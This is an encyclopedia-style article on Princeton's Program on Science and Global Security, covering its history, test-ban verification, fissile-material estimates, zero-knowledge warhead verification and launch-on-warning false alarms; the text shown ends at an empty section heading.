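# Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security and AI in nuclear risk

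## The program's history, people and way of working

The Program on Science and Global Security (SGS) is a research group at Princeton University whose members, mainly physicists and engineers, study how to control, reduce and eliminate nuclear weapons. The physicists Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel founded it in 1974, and since 2001 it has belonged to the university's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA).

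Much of the group's work concerns fissile material, mainly highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, which can sustain the explosive chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. In that reaction, neutrons split atomic nuclei, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. Both materials are hard to obtain. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, which a bomb maker must concentrate, today with thousands of linked centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a chemical plant must extract it from the used fuel. A workable uranium bomb takes about 50 kilograms, according to Hand's *Worriers and Optimists*, a profile of the group in Princeton's alumni magazine.

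Other SGS work concerns how states would use the weapons they have. Nuclear command and control (NC3) means the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Early warning is the detection of incoming missiles by satellites and radar. Under launch on warning, a state fires its own missiles after those sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded, so a false report could start a war. Von Hippel told Cool (2021), in *A Scientist in the Public Square*, that "the danger is accidents."

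### Plutonium and the founding

Feiveson came to the subject through government, working at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1963 to 1967. There he wrote the first draft of the safeguards article in what became the 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which puts civilian nuclear programs under international inspection. His 1972 Princeton thesis, *Latent Proliferation*, argued that civilian nuclear power gives a country a foundation for making weapons. He worried most about the US Atomic Energy Commission's plan for a fleet of breeder reactors, which would run on plutonium and produce more of it. In May 1974 India tested its first nuclear weapon, using plutonium it had produced and separated with the commission's help, as the program recounts in its obituary of Feiveson, *Harold A. Feiveson, 1935–2025* (2025).

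Von Hippel arrived that year on a one-year research appointment. He had taught theoretical physics at Stanford, where the Vietnam War turned him toward policy, and had just worked on an American Physical Society study of reactor safety. He joined Princeton's Center for Environmental Studies, where he and Feiveson set up the Program on Nuclear Policy Alternatives. In 2001 the program was renamed SGS and formally joined the policy school.

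Their first campaign was against using plutonium as reactor fuel. In 1976 they published "The plutonium economy: why we should wait and why we can wait" with the energy analyst Robert Williams and the former weapon designer Theodore Taylor. Von Hippel argued that extracting plutonium from used fuel would pay only if raw uranium became far more expensive. The Carter administration gave up reprocessing, and Congress ended the breeder reactor program in 1983.

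Accounts differ on how much of this was the group's doing. Hand presents the administration as persuaded by von Hippel's analysis, but von Hippel (1995) wrote in *Working in the White House On Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control* that he supplied "analytical ammunition" after the White House had already decided to cancel the demonstration breeder at Clinch River. Ted Postol, who ran a similar group at MIT, told Hand that the Princeton researchers could claim "enormous influence" on how policymakers think about the diversion of civilian nuclear technology to weapons. His praise is informed, but it comes from a colleague in the same line of work.

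### Public-interest science as a method

In 1970, while still at Stanford, von Hippel and his graduate student Joel Primack studied how scientific advice reaches the US government. They concluded that officials sometimes used advisers to legitimize political decisions, and in their book *Advice and Dissent* they called for more openness. Von Hippel then made a career of giving advice from outside government. He works from open sources, publishes his calculations so that others can check them, and takes the results in person to officials, legislators and foreign scientists. He did this for twenty years without a security clearance, then spent 16 months in the Clinton White House, working mainly on the security of nuclear materials in the former Soviet Union.

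In a 1985 article, Feiveson, von Hippel and their Princeton colleague Richard Ullman argued that the United States and the Soviet Union could each cut to about 2,000 deployed warheads, roughly a tenth of what they had. Ullman reworked the argument for the *New York Times Magazine*, and von Hippel took it to Moscow. In February 1987 he presented it to Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet weapons physicist turned dissident, in an apartment that the KGB had bugged. Sakharov said a real answer would have to cover attacks on the missiles themselves, missile defenses, malfunctions, the vulnerability of command and control, and the psychology of leaders. According to the KGB transcript, quoted in *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa 2019), he concluded, "It's just impossible to do it on the back of an envelope." A few physicists with public data can estimate what a given number of warheads would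 destroy, but they are much less able to predict how a frightened leader would behave.

### The test-ban case

The best-documented example of the method is von Hippel's work with Soviet scientists on verifying a ban on nuclear tests. A 1963 treaty had banned all but underground tests, and talks on banning those had failed because the United States insisted on at least five or six on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than two or three. On August 6, 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev began a unilateral moratorium. The Reagan administration declined to join, and its spokesmen said that nobody could verify a moratorium, that the Soviets might be cheating with small tests, and that the United States needed to test new missile warheads.

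That October, at a conference in Copenhagen, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, suggested to von Hippel that a nongovernmental group might do the verifying. Von Hippel looked for willing groups and helped Velikhov bring three candidates to a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. The US Geological Survey could not take part without the administration's consent. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators, would proceed only if the United States joined the moratorium. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group whose physicist Thomas Cochran had been developing a similar plan. The first American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on July 9 and began work on three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site.

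American opponents of a test ban argued that the Soviets could hide a nuclear test by waiting for an earthquake and setting off the bomb while its signal was being recorded. In July 1986 von Hippel showed Gorbachev why this would probably fail, using a record that a seismic array in Norway had made on September 14, 1979. Between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, the signal from a magnitude-5.8 earthquake near the Aleutian Islands hides everything else, but between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz it is weak enough that a small explosion in Kazakhstan stands out. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) describes the explosion as 500 tons of chemical explosive, while *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes it as a half-kiloton nuclear test. The two sizes are the same, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the point about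 detection.

Representative Edward Markey displayed the first seismogram in the House, and in August 1986 the House voted to cut off money for tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets also refrained from them. Markey's aide Christopher Paine, in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*, remembered the vote as "a complete surprise" even to supporters of a ban. The Senate took six more years to follow, and Gorbachev meanwhile let Soviet testing resume in February 1987. The law that President George H. W. Bush signed in October 1992 still allowed up to 15 tests for safety and reliability. Von Hippel and two other physicists discussed these tests with the weapons laboratories in May 1993, and Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary then decided that none was necessary.

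Princeton University says in *Princeton SPIA's Program on Science and Global Security celebrates 50 years* that SGS's work with Soviet scientists "contributed to the end of nuclear testing by the superpowers." Outside scholarship supports a broader version of this claim, involving more people and more causes. The main authority, Matthew Evangelista of Cornell University, found in *The paradox of state strength* (1995) that a transnational community of disarmament proponents had "considerable success" in influencing Soviet policy on testing and missile defense. His *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023) also lists other causes, including the cost of the arms race to the Soviet economy, rough parity between the two arsenals, and popular protest in the United States. Many observers give the scientists almost no credit, a view he wrote *Unarmed Forces* to rebut.

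Within that community, von Hippel was a broker and a technical briefer. He acted as chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, a small membership organization, and suspected that the title made him sound grander to the Soviets than he was. Cochran and Velikhov led the monitoring project, and Velikhov, in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute* (1997), called Cochran "the real action." In the best-known story about the project, which von Hippel has often repeated from Velikhov, Gorbachev faced resistance in the Politburo and wondered whether to stop, and Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." But in the 1997 interview, Velikhov said that he had discussed the idea with Gorbachev before the Copenhagen meeting and obtained permission later, so the Americans' arrival was less of a fait accompli than the story implies.

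### The journal and the school

The same contacts led to a journal, *Science & Global Security*. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet Space Research Institute, proposed it, and he, Feiveson and von Hippel founded it in 1989 with an editorial board of American and Soviet scientists. Many of its early papers came from a joint study of how to detect and dismantle warheads. The journal now covers nuclear, biological, chemical, space and cyber technologies, and SGS still edits it.

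Arms control needed peer review because its technical claims served governments and few readers could check them. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes a conference in the late 1950s at which Soviet and American scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and the handling of data. Later, American opponents of a test ban claimed that a huge underground cavern could reduce an explosion's signal by a factor of 300, a figure that von Hippel and colleagues call exaggerated. Specialist referees can judge such a number for legislators, who have no means of doing so themselves, and the journal's board, with members from both countries, made it harder to pass off a national position as a finding. This protection is imperfect because the field is so small. Feiveson, who edited the journal until 2010, also co-wrote a 1993 article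 in it on the disposal of plutonium. Tests by laboratories outside this small group are therefore an important check.

The school began because von Hippel and Sagdeev saw few young Russian scientists who knew anything about arms control. The program's forerunner and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology held an eight-day session outside Moscow in September 1989, and Princeton hosted the next one. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, then ran the meetings for decades before they returned to Princeton in 2020. More than 700 researchers from almost 50 countries have attended, according to the program's *Princeton School on Science and Global Security Book of Abstracts* (2025). Topics in 2025 ranged from antineutrino detectors for submarine reactors to AI-generated satellite images for training inspection software. Most of the speakers worked elsewhere, and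 their conclusions are not the program's.

### Later leaders

Christopher Chyba, an astrophysicist who had served on the White House national security staff, joined the founders as co-director in 2005 and led the program from 2006 to 2016. Under him, the program also began studying biological weapons, disease surveillance and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. It founded the International Panel on Fissile Materials in 2006. Since 2016 the co-directors have been the physicist Zia Mian and Alexander Glaser, whose research includes ways to inspect warheads.

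Since 1998, SGS has brought together a group of Indian and Pakistani physicists to study the arms race in South Asia. Its members include Mian, A. H. Nayyar and M. V. Ramana, and included R. Rajaraman until his death in July 2025. SGS also helped establish the Scientific Advisory Group of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and Mian co-chairs the 15-member group. The 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons, their use and the threat of their use, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

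Feiveson died on July 10, 2025, at age 90. That autumn Sébastien Philippe left for a professorship at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and won a MacArthur Fellowship, an unconditional award of $800,000, as the university reported in *Sébastien Philippe named MacArthur Fellow*. He had used declassified documents to reconstruct the fallout from French nuclear tests in the Pacific, and he remains a visiting researcher at SGS. Former members have started a group in Hamburg.

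The program depends heavily on private foundations. The MacArthur Foundation has given it more than $18 million since 2001, according to an editorial note to Mian and Von Hippel (2023), *Training Scientists for the Long, Global Struggle Against Nuclear Weapons*. In December 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York approved two years of core support, which Princeton SPIA puts at $800,000 in *Carnegie Corporation Awards $800,000 Core Support Grant to SGS*. A separate Carnegie grant from September 2025 pays for a study of whether AI, new sensors and missile defenses could make nuclear forces easier to find and destroy, according to the corporation's grant record, *Princeton University*.

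### Research with a declared aim

SGS states that its research supports the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and "the verified and irreversible elimination of all nuclear weapons."

One argument for such advocacy is that scientists without a declared cause are seldom neutral either. Those in Barth's account still divided by nationality. When advocates publish their commitment, readers at least know what to watch for. Advocates also prepare work that nobody may ask for until years later. Glaser told Hand that officials in Washington suddenly began to telephone for the fissile-material panel's reports when President Obama called in 2009 for a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons.

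One objection to the program's approach is that a group that wants disarmament will tend to study the dangers of nuclear weapons more closely than whatever deterrence may prevent, even if its calculations are correct. Its roles can also overlap. SGS initiated the campaign for a United Nations study of the effects of nuclear war, and Philippe now sits on the panel that is to carry it out. Governments can also exploit sympathetic scientists. Von Hippel was wary in 1983 of being used for Soviet propaganda, and he later told Cool that Velikhov "used me to help Gorbachev legitimize his position" with hardliners.

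These objections are weakest against results that a critic can reproduce, such as a filtered seismogram, and strongest against choices of scenario and policy. In 1986 the seismologists could use measurements to answer the charge that small Soviet tests would go undetected, but not the Reagan administration's other claim, that the United States needed new warheads and therefore had to keep testing.

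## Counting bomb material and checking warheads

A state's stock of fissile material limits how many nuclear weapons it could have. SGS hosts the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of arms-control experts from several countries that estimates these stocks. According to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), the world had about 1,240 metric tons of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and 570 tons of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025.

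### Estimating national stocks

Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues wrote in 2015 that only the United States and the United Kingdom had published inventories of their military material. For other states, IPFM works largely from production history. Its researchers estimate what a plant made from its size and how long it ran, then subtract what the state has used. For Pakistan's HEU, they start from an assumed output of 5.6 tons and subtract about 100 kilograms for its nuclear tests. For North Korea's plutonium, they start from the 37 kilograms the country reportedly declared in 2008, add what it could have extracted from three later loads of reactor fuel, and allow for six tests.

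For civilian plutonium, the panel relies mostly on governments' annual reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs. China has not reported for any year after 2016, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). The panel therefore still lists China's civilian stock as the 40.9 kilograms in its last report, although China has finished building a reprocessing plant with four times the design capacity of its pilot plant.

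The country figures below come from *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Mian and three other IPFM researchers wrote the part with these figures, so the yearbook is not an independent check on the panel.

| State | HEU in or available for weapons (metric tons) | Plutonium in or available for weapons (metric tons) |
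|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 ± 120 | 88 ± 8 |
| United States | 361 | 38.4 |
| France | 25 ± 6 | 6 ± 1 |
| United Kingdom | 22 | 3.2 |
| China | 14 ± 3 | 2.9 ± 0.6 |
| Pakistan | 5.5 ± 1.6 | 0.62 ± 0.21 |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.87 ± 0.1 |
| India | none listed | 0.73 ± 0.17 |
| North Korea | uncertain | 0.04 |

The uncertainty in Russia's HEU stock, 120 tons either way, is larger than the combined weapon HEU of every country ranked below the United States. That margin also depends on the assumption that the Soviet Union stopped all HEU production in 1988, and the researchers warn that the true stock may be larger. IPFM's table lists 25 tons for France, which may be far too high. A 2014 study by Philippe and Glaser of the French enrichment plant at Pierrelatte supports an estimate of 6 to 10 tons, because the plant may have been smaller than analysts had assumed and run for less time. IPFM gives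 this lower estimate in a note. Accounts like these can show which states hold most of the material, but they could easily miss a hidden stock large enough for hundreds of weapons.

One way to estimate how many weapons a stockpile could yield is to divide it by the "significant quantity," the amount around which IAEA inspectors set their goals. The agency defines it as roughly the amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded," as quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, which allows for losses in manufacturing, so the world's 570 tons come to about 71,000 significant quantities. A skilled weapon state needs less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, and Feiveson and colleagues estimate that the average modern warhead contains about 3 kilograms,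 plus 15 to 25 kilograms of HEU. By their own conversion, the world's plutonium and HEU in 2014 were enough for more than 200,000 weapons. That figure measures only potential, since about 430 of today's 570 tons of plutonium are either civilian or covered by a pledge not to use them in weapons.

### The argument of *Unmaking the Bomb*

Feiveson, Glaser, Mian and von Hippel turned this accounting into a plan for disarmament in their book *Unmaking the Bomb* (2014). They start from the premise that every nuclear weapon requires fissile material and that making it is the hard part. The Manhattan Project put the largest share of its people and resources into enriching uranium in Tennessee, not into designing the bomb. Bunn (2015), reviewing the book, agreed that most states with the material could make at least a crude explosive, and that some particularly sophisticated terrorist groups might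 too.

Their next premise is that fissile material outlasts the warheads. The world had more than 65,000 warheads at the peak. When they wrote, it had about 10,000 operational ones but still held about 1,845 tons of fissile material. The total for 2025 is 1,810 tons, a drop much smaller than the uncertainty. France, for example, has since said that it will make new weapons, as necessary, from material it took out of its arsenal in the 1990s.

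Civilian and naval stocks should be counted along with weapon stocks, because a weapon designer can use them too. The authors write that the largest illicit diversion so far may have been several hundred kilograms of HEU that went secretly to Israel in the 1960s from an American plant making naval fuel.

They conclude that states should stop producing and using HEU and separated plutonium for any purpose, and dispose of existing stocks as irreversibly as they can. A government that wanted to rearm would then have to make new material, which would take time and give other states a better chance of noticing. The argument is weaker for uranium than for plutonium, because most power reactors need low-enriched uranium and a plant that makes it can quickly switch to weapon-grade. They acknowledge this and suggest putting such plants under multinational control. They also treated uranium below 20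 percent uranium-235 as unusable in weapons without further enrichment. Mian and his colleagues on the SIPRI estimates now write that studies show a practical weapon is possible with uranium enriched above 10 percent, which some proposed small reactors would use.

Governments have shown little interest in a production ban. The United States first proposed one in the 1950s, and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, has considered the idea since 1993 without producing a treaty. India and Pakistan are still making material for weapons, and Israel probably is. The authors also proposed measures that need no new treaty. The United States and Russia had already blended more than 650 tons of HEU down into reactor fuel, and could declare much more HEU excess. Cooperation has since declined. In May 2025 the United States ended its program to dilute and dispose of surplus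 plutonium and offered the material to industry. In October 2025 Russia formally left the agreement under which each country was to dispose of at least 34 tons.

Pakistan objects that a ban on future production alone would preserve India's advantage in existing stocks, and it wants a treaty to cover them too. The two countries have nearly equal amounts of plutonium set aside for weapons, but India also has roughly 10 tons of plutonium from power reactors outside international inspection, which it intends for breeder reactors. At 5 kilograms per weapon, the figure Feiveson and colleagues use, that would be enough for about 2,000 weapons. They reply that Pakistan has been stalling while it builds up its own stockpile, and that a treaty could include monitoring of existing material that states declare excess. Pakistan may well be stalling, but that does not make its complaint wrong, and the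 monitoring would cover India's plutonium only if India declared it excess. Their broader proposal to end the use of plutonium fuel everywhere would address Pakistan's objection better, because it would remove India's stated reason for keeping the material.

Supporters of civilian plutonium argue that used fuel still contains energy, and that breeder reactors could make uranium supplies last far longer. The authors object mainly to the cost, as von Hippel did in the 1970s. Over five decades, more than half a dozen countries spent over $100 billion on breeders and largely failed to commercialize them. Mixing plutonium into fuel for ordinary reactors costs much more than using fresh uranium and complicates waste disposal. Britain has stopped reprocessing but still owns 116.8 tons of separated plutonium. In *The Material World of Nuclear Weapons*, another review of the book, Doyle (2015) accepted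 that the world can benefit from civilian nuclear power without weapon-usable material. The economic case is persuasive while uranium stays cheap, but it is less likely to sway Russia or India, which are still pursuing breeders.

### Confirming a warhead without learning its design

An inspector cannot use estimates of national stocks to determine what is inside a sealed container. US–Russian treaties have limited deployed weapons, which inspectors could count by silo, submarine and bomber. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement would need warhead verification, in which inspectors confirm that an object presented as a nuclear warhead is one. Otherwise the owner, or "host," could hand over a fake and keep the real weapon.

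Inspectors could check a warhead by taking a radiograph, but the image would show them the design. That would expose the warhead's vulnerabilities and perhaps help another country build a bomb. Engineers have therefore worked on "information barriers," electronic systems that take the secret measurement and show only a green or red light. The host country could still rig the electronics, or the inspector could bug them, so each side has to trust the other.

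In 2012, Glaser, the computer scientist Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, a physicist at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, proposed never recording the secret. Their conference paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, used an idea from cryptography called a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice wants to convince Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the marbles in each bucket. If the two totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob doesn't know how many of the marbles came from them.

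The three published a simpler version for warheads in *Nature* in 2014. It needs a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The two sides agree on a total count for every detector. The host then secretly "preloads" each detector with that total minus the count expected from neutrons passing through the reference warhead.

Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 and that, at one position, a real warhead lets through enough neutrons to add 600 counts. The host preloads that detector with 400. After exposure, a true match gives about 1,000, the same as if nothing had stood in the beam. Random variation is about the square root of the total, or 32. A substitute that lets through 750 gives 1,150, which exceeds the agreed total by almost five times the random variation. With a genuine warhead, every detector should read about 1,000, so the inspector sees a flat image that could have been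 predicted in advance. The random variation reveals nothing about the warhead either, because the preload also varies randomly, and its variation combines with that of the neutron counts to match what is expected for a total of 1,000.

A dishonest host could preload a detector with a count of 250 so that the fake passes. To prevent this, the inspector randomly assigns the detectors to the objects after the preloading.

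| | Real warhead (adds 600) | Fake (adds 750) |
|---|---|---|
| Preload for the real warhead (400) | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| Preload for the fake (250) | 850 | 1,000 |

With two objects, the host has an even chance of a pairing that hides the fake. The chance of getting such a pairing in five rounds out of five is about 3 percent. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, give the inspector's confidence as 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five. Using more objects also makes cheating easier to detect. Suppose the host presents nine fakes alongside the reference warhead, with nine preloads to match them, and a mismatched pair has a 10 percent chance of passing. There is a 10 percent chance that the one honest preload is paired with the real warhead, in which case the host escapes detection. In the other 90 percent of cases, a mismatch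 has a 10 percent chance of passing, which adds 9 percentage points. The host's total chance of escaping detection in a single round is therefore 19 percent.

### The laboratory test

The early results came from computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then built the apparatus at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and described it in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Two-inch cubes of aluminum and steel, arranged in a pattern under an aluminum hood, stood in for the warhead. Behind them were seven glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of a superheated fluorocarbon. When a fast neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet can boil into a visible bubble about six times as wide, so the detector records the count without electronics. Pressure turns the bubbles back into droplets, and the host can preload a tube by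 exposing it to neutrons.

The team sent 14-million-electron-volt neutrons through five arrangements of cubes, ten times each, for an agreed total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. When the cubes matched the reference pattern, the counts varied around that total as chance predicts. A true match would produce a deviation at least that large 47 percent of the time. The test easily caught three of the four fakes, one with the pattern reversed from left to right, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. For each, the probability of so large a deviation by chance was far below one in a trillion. For the fourth fake, which had one steel cube replaced by aluminum, the probability was 1.3 percent, so an inspector who rejected only results below 1 percent would have passed it. The team suggested repeated testing for results like this.

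The experiment is good evidence that the physical comparison works on simple objects. It used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no plutonium or uranium, whereas the protocol calls for several angles and energies. Philippe and colleagues also had to correct their counts for bubbles that hid one another in photographs. They concluded that further work needed more bubbles, other energies and nuclear materials.

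### Trusting the reference warhead and its radiation

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory outside the Princeton group, had already reviewed the 2014 proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They liked the inspector's late choice and the preloaded detectors but saw no way around the need for an authentic reference. The protocol shows only that objects are alike, so without a trusted warhead among them, they wrote, all the objects could match "an empty container." *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), which describes a rival method with the same weakness, offers one remedy. Inspectors would arrive unannounced at a randomly chosen launch site and pick a warhead from a missile on active duty, because a state that relies on its deterrent is unlikely to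 keep fakes there. Under the Princeton protocol, they would then have to guard that warhead between inspections, because it must be present at each one. The need for a trusted reference remains in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), which compares each object with a previously authenticated "golden copy."

The reviewers also worried that a failed measurement could reveal secrets. A detector that received no exposure would show only its preload, 400 in the example above, and the inspector could subtract that from 1,000 to get the secret 600. Slight misalignments could leak the same information gradually over many inspections. Glaser and Goldston suggested that the inspector first photograph the detectors without developing the film. The host would then check the detectors in private and release them only if they showed nothing secret, and the inspector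 would compare them with the photographs. Even a flawless system would check only the warheads a state chose to present. Glaser and Goldston called the search for undeclared warheads "(very) important" but did not address it, and the margins in IPFM's accounts are wide enough to allow for many of them.

There are also doubts about whether radiation can reliably identify a warhead. In *Uniqueness, Reproducibility and Discrimination of Nuclear Warhead Gamma Signatures*, Christopher Fichtlscherer and Moritz Kütt (2024) simulated three systems that identify a warhead by the gamma rays it gives off, two from Princeton and one from Sandia. They tried to fool the systems with reactor-grade plutonium and with mixtures of other radioactive materials, and found that many signatures are not unique and may be open to imitation. They did this work at a peace research institute in Hamburg, which introduces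 it in *How do we know that there is no cheating in nuclear disarmament?*. Both have ties to the program, since Fichtlscherer had been a visiting student at SGS and Kütt helps compile IPFM's estimates.

Fichtlscherer, by then at MIT, presented further results at the Princeton School in October 2025. A system that passively records gamma rays can reject a real warhead because natural aging has changed its emissions, and some fakes could pass. These findings do not apply to the neutron protocol. Neutron transmission depends on how much of each material is in the beam, so it is probably harder to imitate and should change less with age. A test on aluminum and steel cubes cannot confirm either expectation.

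## Launch on warning: records, simulations and a decision experiment

Warhead counts do not show how quickly a state would fire its weapons, or on what evidence. Much of what the public knows about this comes from Bruce Blair, who died in 2020. According to Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*, Blair was an Air Force launch officer from 1972 to 1974 for Minuteman missiles, the American land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and later became a research scholar at SGS. In the 1980s he led a study for Congress on whether the American command system could survive a nuclear war. Von Hippel (2023) recalled in *Bruce Blair Memorial Lecture 2023* that the Pentagon seized every copy of the draft. Blair worked largely from interviews, his own service and declassified papers, so outsiders cannot repeat his research the way they can check a seismogram.

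### From detection to order

Blair reconstructed the American procedure by interviewing former officers of NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) summarize it and his account of the Russian procedure in *Early Warning in South Asia*. Both assume an attack by ICBMs, which take about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia.

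In the American version, a satellite detects the heat of a missile's exhaust about half a minute after launch. Staff at a ground station take about 15 seconds to decide whether to pass the signal on. NORAD's commander then has three minutes to judge how reliable it is. The commander telephones the ground station to rule out an equipment fault, and asks intelligence analysts whether the political situation points to war. If confidence is medium or high, the warning goes up the chain to the president, possibly before ground radars have confirmed it.

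| Step | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| First detection by satellite | About 30 seconds after launch | About 1 minute after launch |
| Warning reaches the leaders | 4–6 minutes after launch | 4–6 minutes after launch |
| Time for leaders to decide | About 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Sending the order | About 2 minutes | 2–3 minutes |
| Firing the missiles | 3 minutes, plus a few more to get clear of the base | Up to 8 minutes |
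| Whole sequence | About 30 minutes | About 20 minutes |

The American missiles would leave just before the incoming warheads destroyed their silos, if every person and machine worked perfectly. The Russian plan has ten minutes to spare, but it allows the president less time to think. Neither schedule works against a submarine close to the coast, whose missiles could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes or less. Blair wrote in *Mad Fiction* (2014), a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, that Soviet submarines could have destroyed Washington before anyone had notified the president.

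The Soviet Union also prepared for the loss of its leaders. Valery Yarynich, a command-and-control expert from the Soviet General Staff, told Blair about Perimeter, a semi-automatic system better known as Dead Hand. Von Hippel says it would launch the Soviet missiles if sensors confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and communications from the Kremlin and the General Staff had been lost. American newspapers called it a doomsday machine. Von Hippel considers it less of a hair trigger than launch on warning, because a false radar signal alone could not set it off. It could also have made it easier for leaders to wait before launching, since a leader sure of retaliation has less reason to hurry, but the Soviets adopted launch on warning as well.

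### False alarms

Mian and colleagues, drawing on Blair's research, report that American early-warning systems produced an average of 2,598 warnings of possible missile attack a year from 1977 to 1984, and that about 5 percent of them needed further analysis. Sunlight reflected from clouds, snow or the sea could blind the satellites or look like a launch. A Senate report traced all 3,703 conferences that officers held on possible missiles between January 1979 and June 1980 to sensor noise, physical phenomena or changes in how the sensors were set up.

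Faulty computers were rarer and more dangerous. According to the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group in Washington, NORAD reported a large attack on November 9, 1979, and American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Borger (2021), in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, blames a training tape left in the system. More false warnings followed in 1980. In the best-known story from these months, an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who was about to call President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. The Arms Control Association dates the call to June 3, 1980, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, which presents declassified records of the false warnings, dates it to November 9, 1979.

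In one of the 1980 cases, NORAD's displays showed an attack that the satellite ground stations had not reported. NORAD had three minutes to judge the warning but took eight to establish that it was baseless. In a real attack, that delay would have left the president five minutes instead of ten. Soviet computers also gave a false warning of incoming American missiles in September 1983, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, went against protocol by treating it as a glitch. In 1995 a Norwegian scientific rocket set off a Russian warning that reached President Yeltsin.

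No false alarm has led to a launch. Defenders of current forces tend to find that somewhat reassuring, while critics think the luck will run out. A paper from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, calls this problem "the catch 22 of close calls," a phrase from the political scientist Scott Sagan. The records show that sensors and computers fail often and that people have so far caught the errors, but they are much less informative about what would happen in a crisis. In the 1980 case, intelligence analysts saw no reason to expect an attack, which helped NORAD dismiss the warning. If armies were already fighting, the same analysts might find an attack quite plausible.

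### The dispute over alert

Blair thought the greatest weakness was in the command system. A few weapons could kill either country's leaders or cut them off from their forces, so neither government could count on retaliating after an attack. This pushed both toward launching on warning, or even striking first. General Lee Butler, a former head of Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, said its planners had "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch."

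In a 1995 book and a 1997 *Scientific American* article with Feiveson and von Hippel, Blair argued for taking missiles off "hair-trigger" alert. This is called de-alerting, and it usually involves physical changes, such as storing warheads apart from missiles, so that a launch would take hours or days rather than minutes. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin instead agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. Blair dismissed the agreement because it "added not a single second to the launch procedures", since computers could restore the targets almost at once.

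The case for launch on warning rests on the vulnerability of missile silos. By the late 1970s the Pentagon had concluded that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to destroy a large share of the Minuteman force in a surprise attack. If the Soviets knew that the United States might launch its Minutemen before Soviet warheads landed, they would have less to gain from attacking. A directive by President Reagan endorsed the option as a way to keep Moscow "uncertain," according to the National Security Archive (2019), which also published an internal critique by the White House adviser William Odom. Critics of de-alerting add that it could make a crisis worse, because if one government began putting its missiles back on alert, the other would have to follow, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike.

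Blair's answer to the first argument was that launch on warning could not be relied on anyway, because the attack might reach Washington before the president could act. Von Hippel adds that submarines at sea, which an enemy cannot target, carry more than enough warheads to destroy any attacker. This also weakens the argument about a race, since a country that can retaliate from the sea loses less by finishing second. But a submarine crew needs an order to launch, and the command system that would send it was the part Blair considered most fragile. Safely giving up launch on warning would therefore require that communications and leaders, or their successors, could survive an attack.

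Critics can also document a risk of keeping nuclear forces on alert. In the 1990s a Pentagon investigation found that hackers could seize a radio transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately obey an unexpected order. Blair wrote that Minuteman crews got no such safeguard, because they might lose their missiles in a surprise attack if they delayed. Later administrations, including Obama's, have kept the option to launch on warning.

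### Five minutes between India and Pakistan

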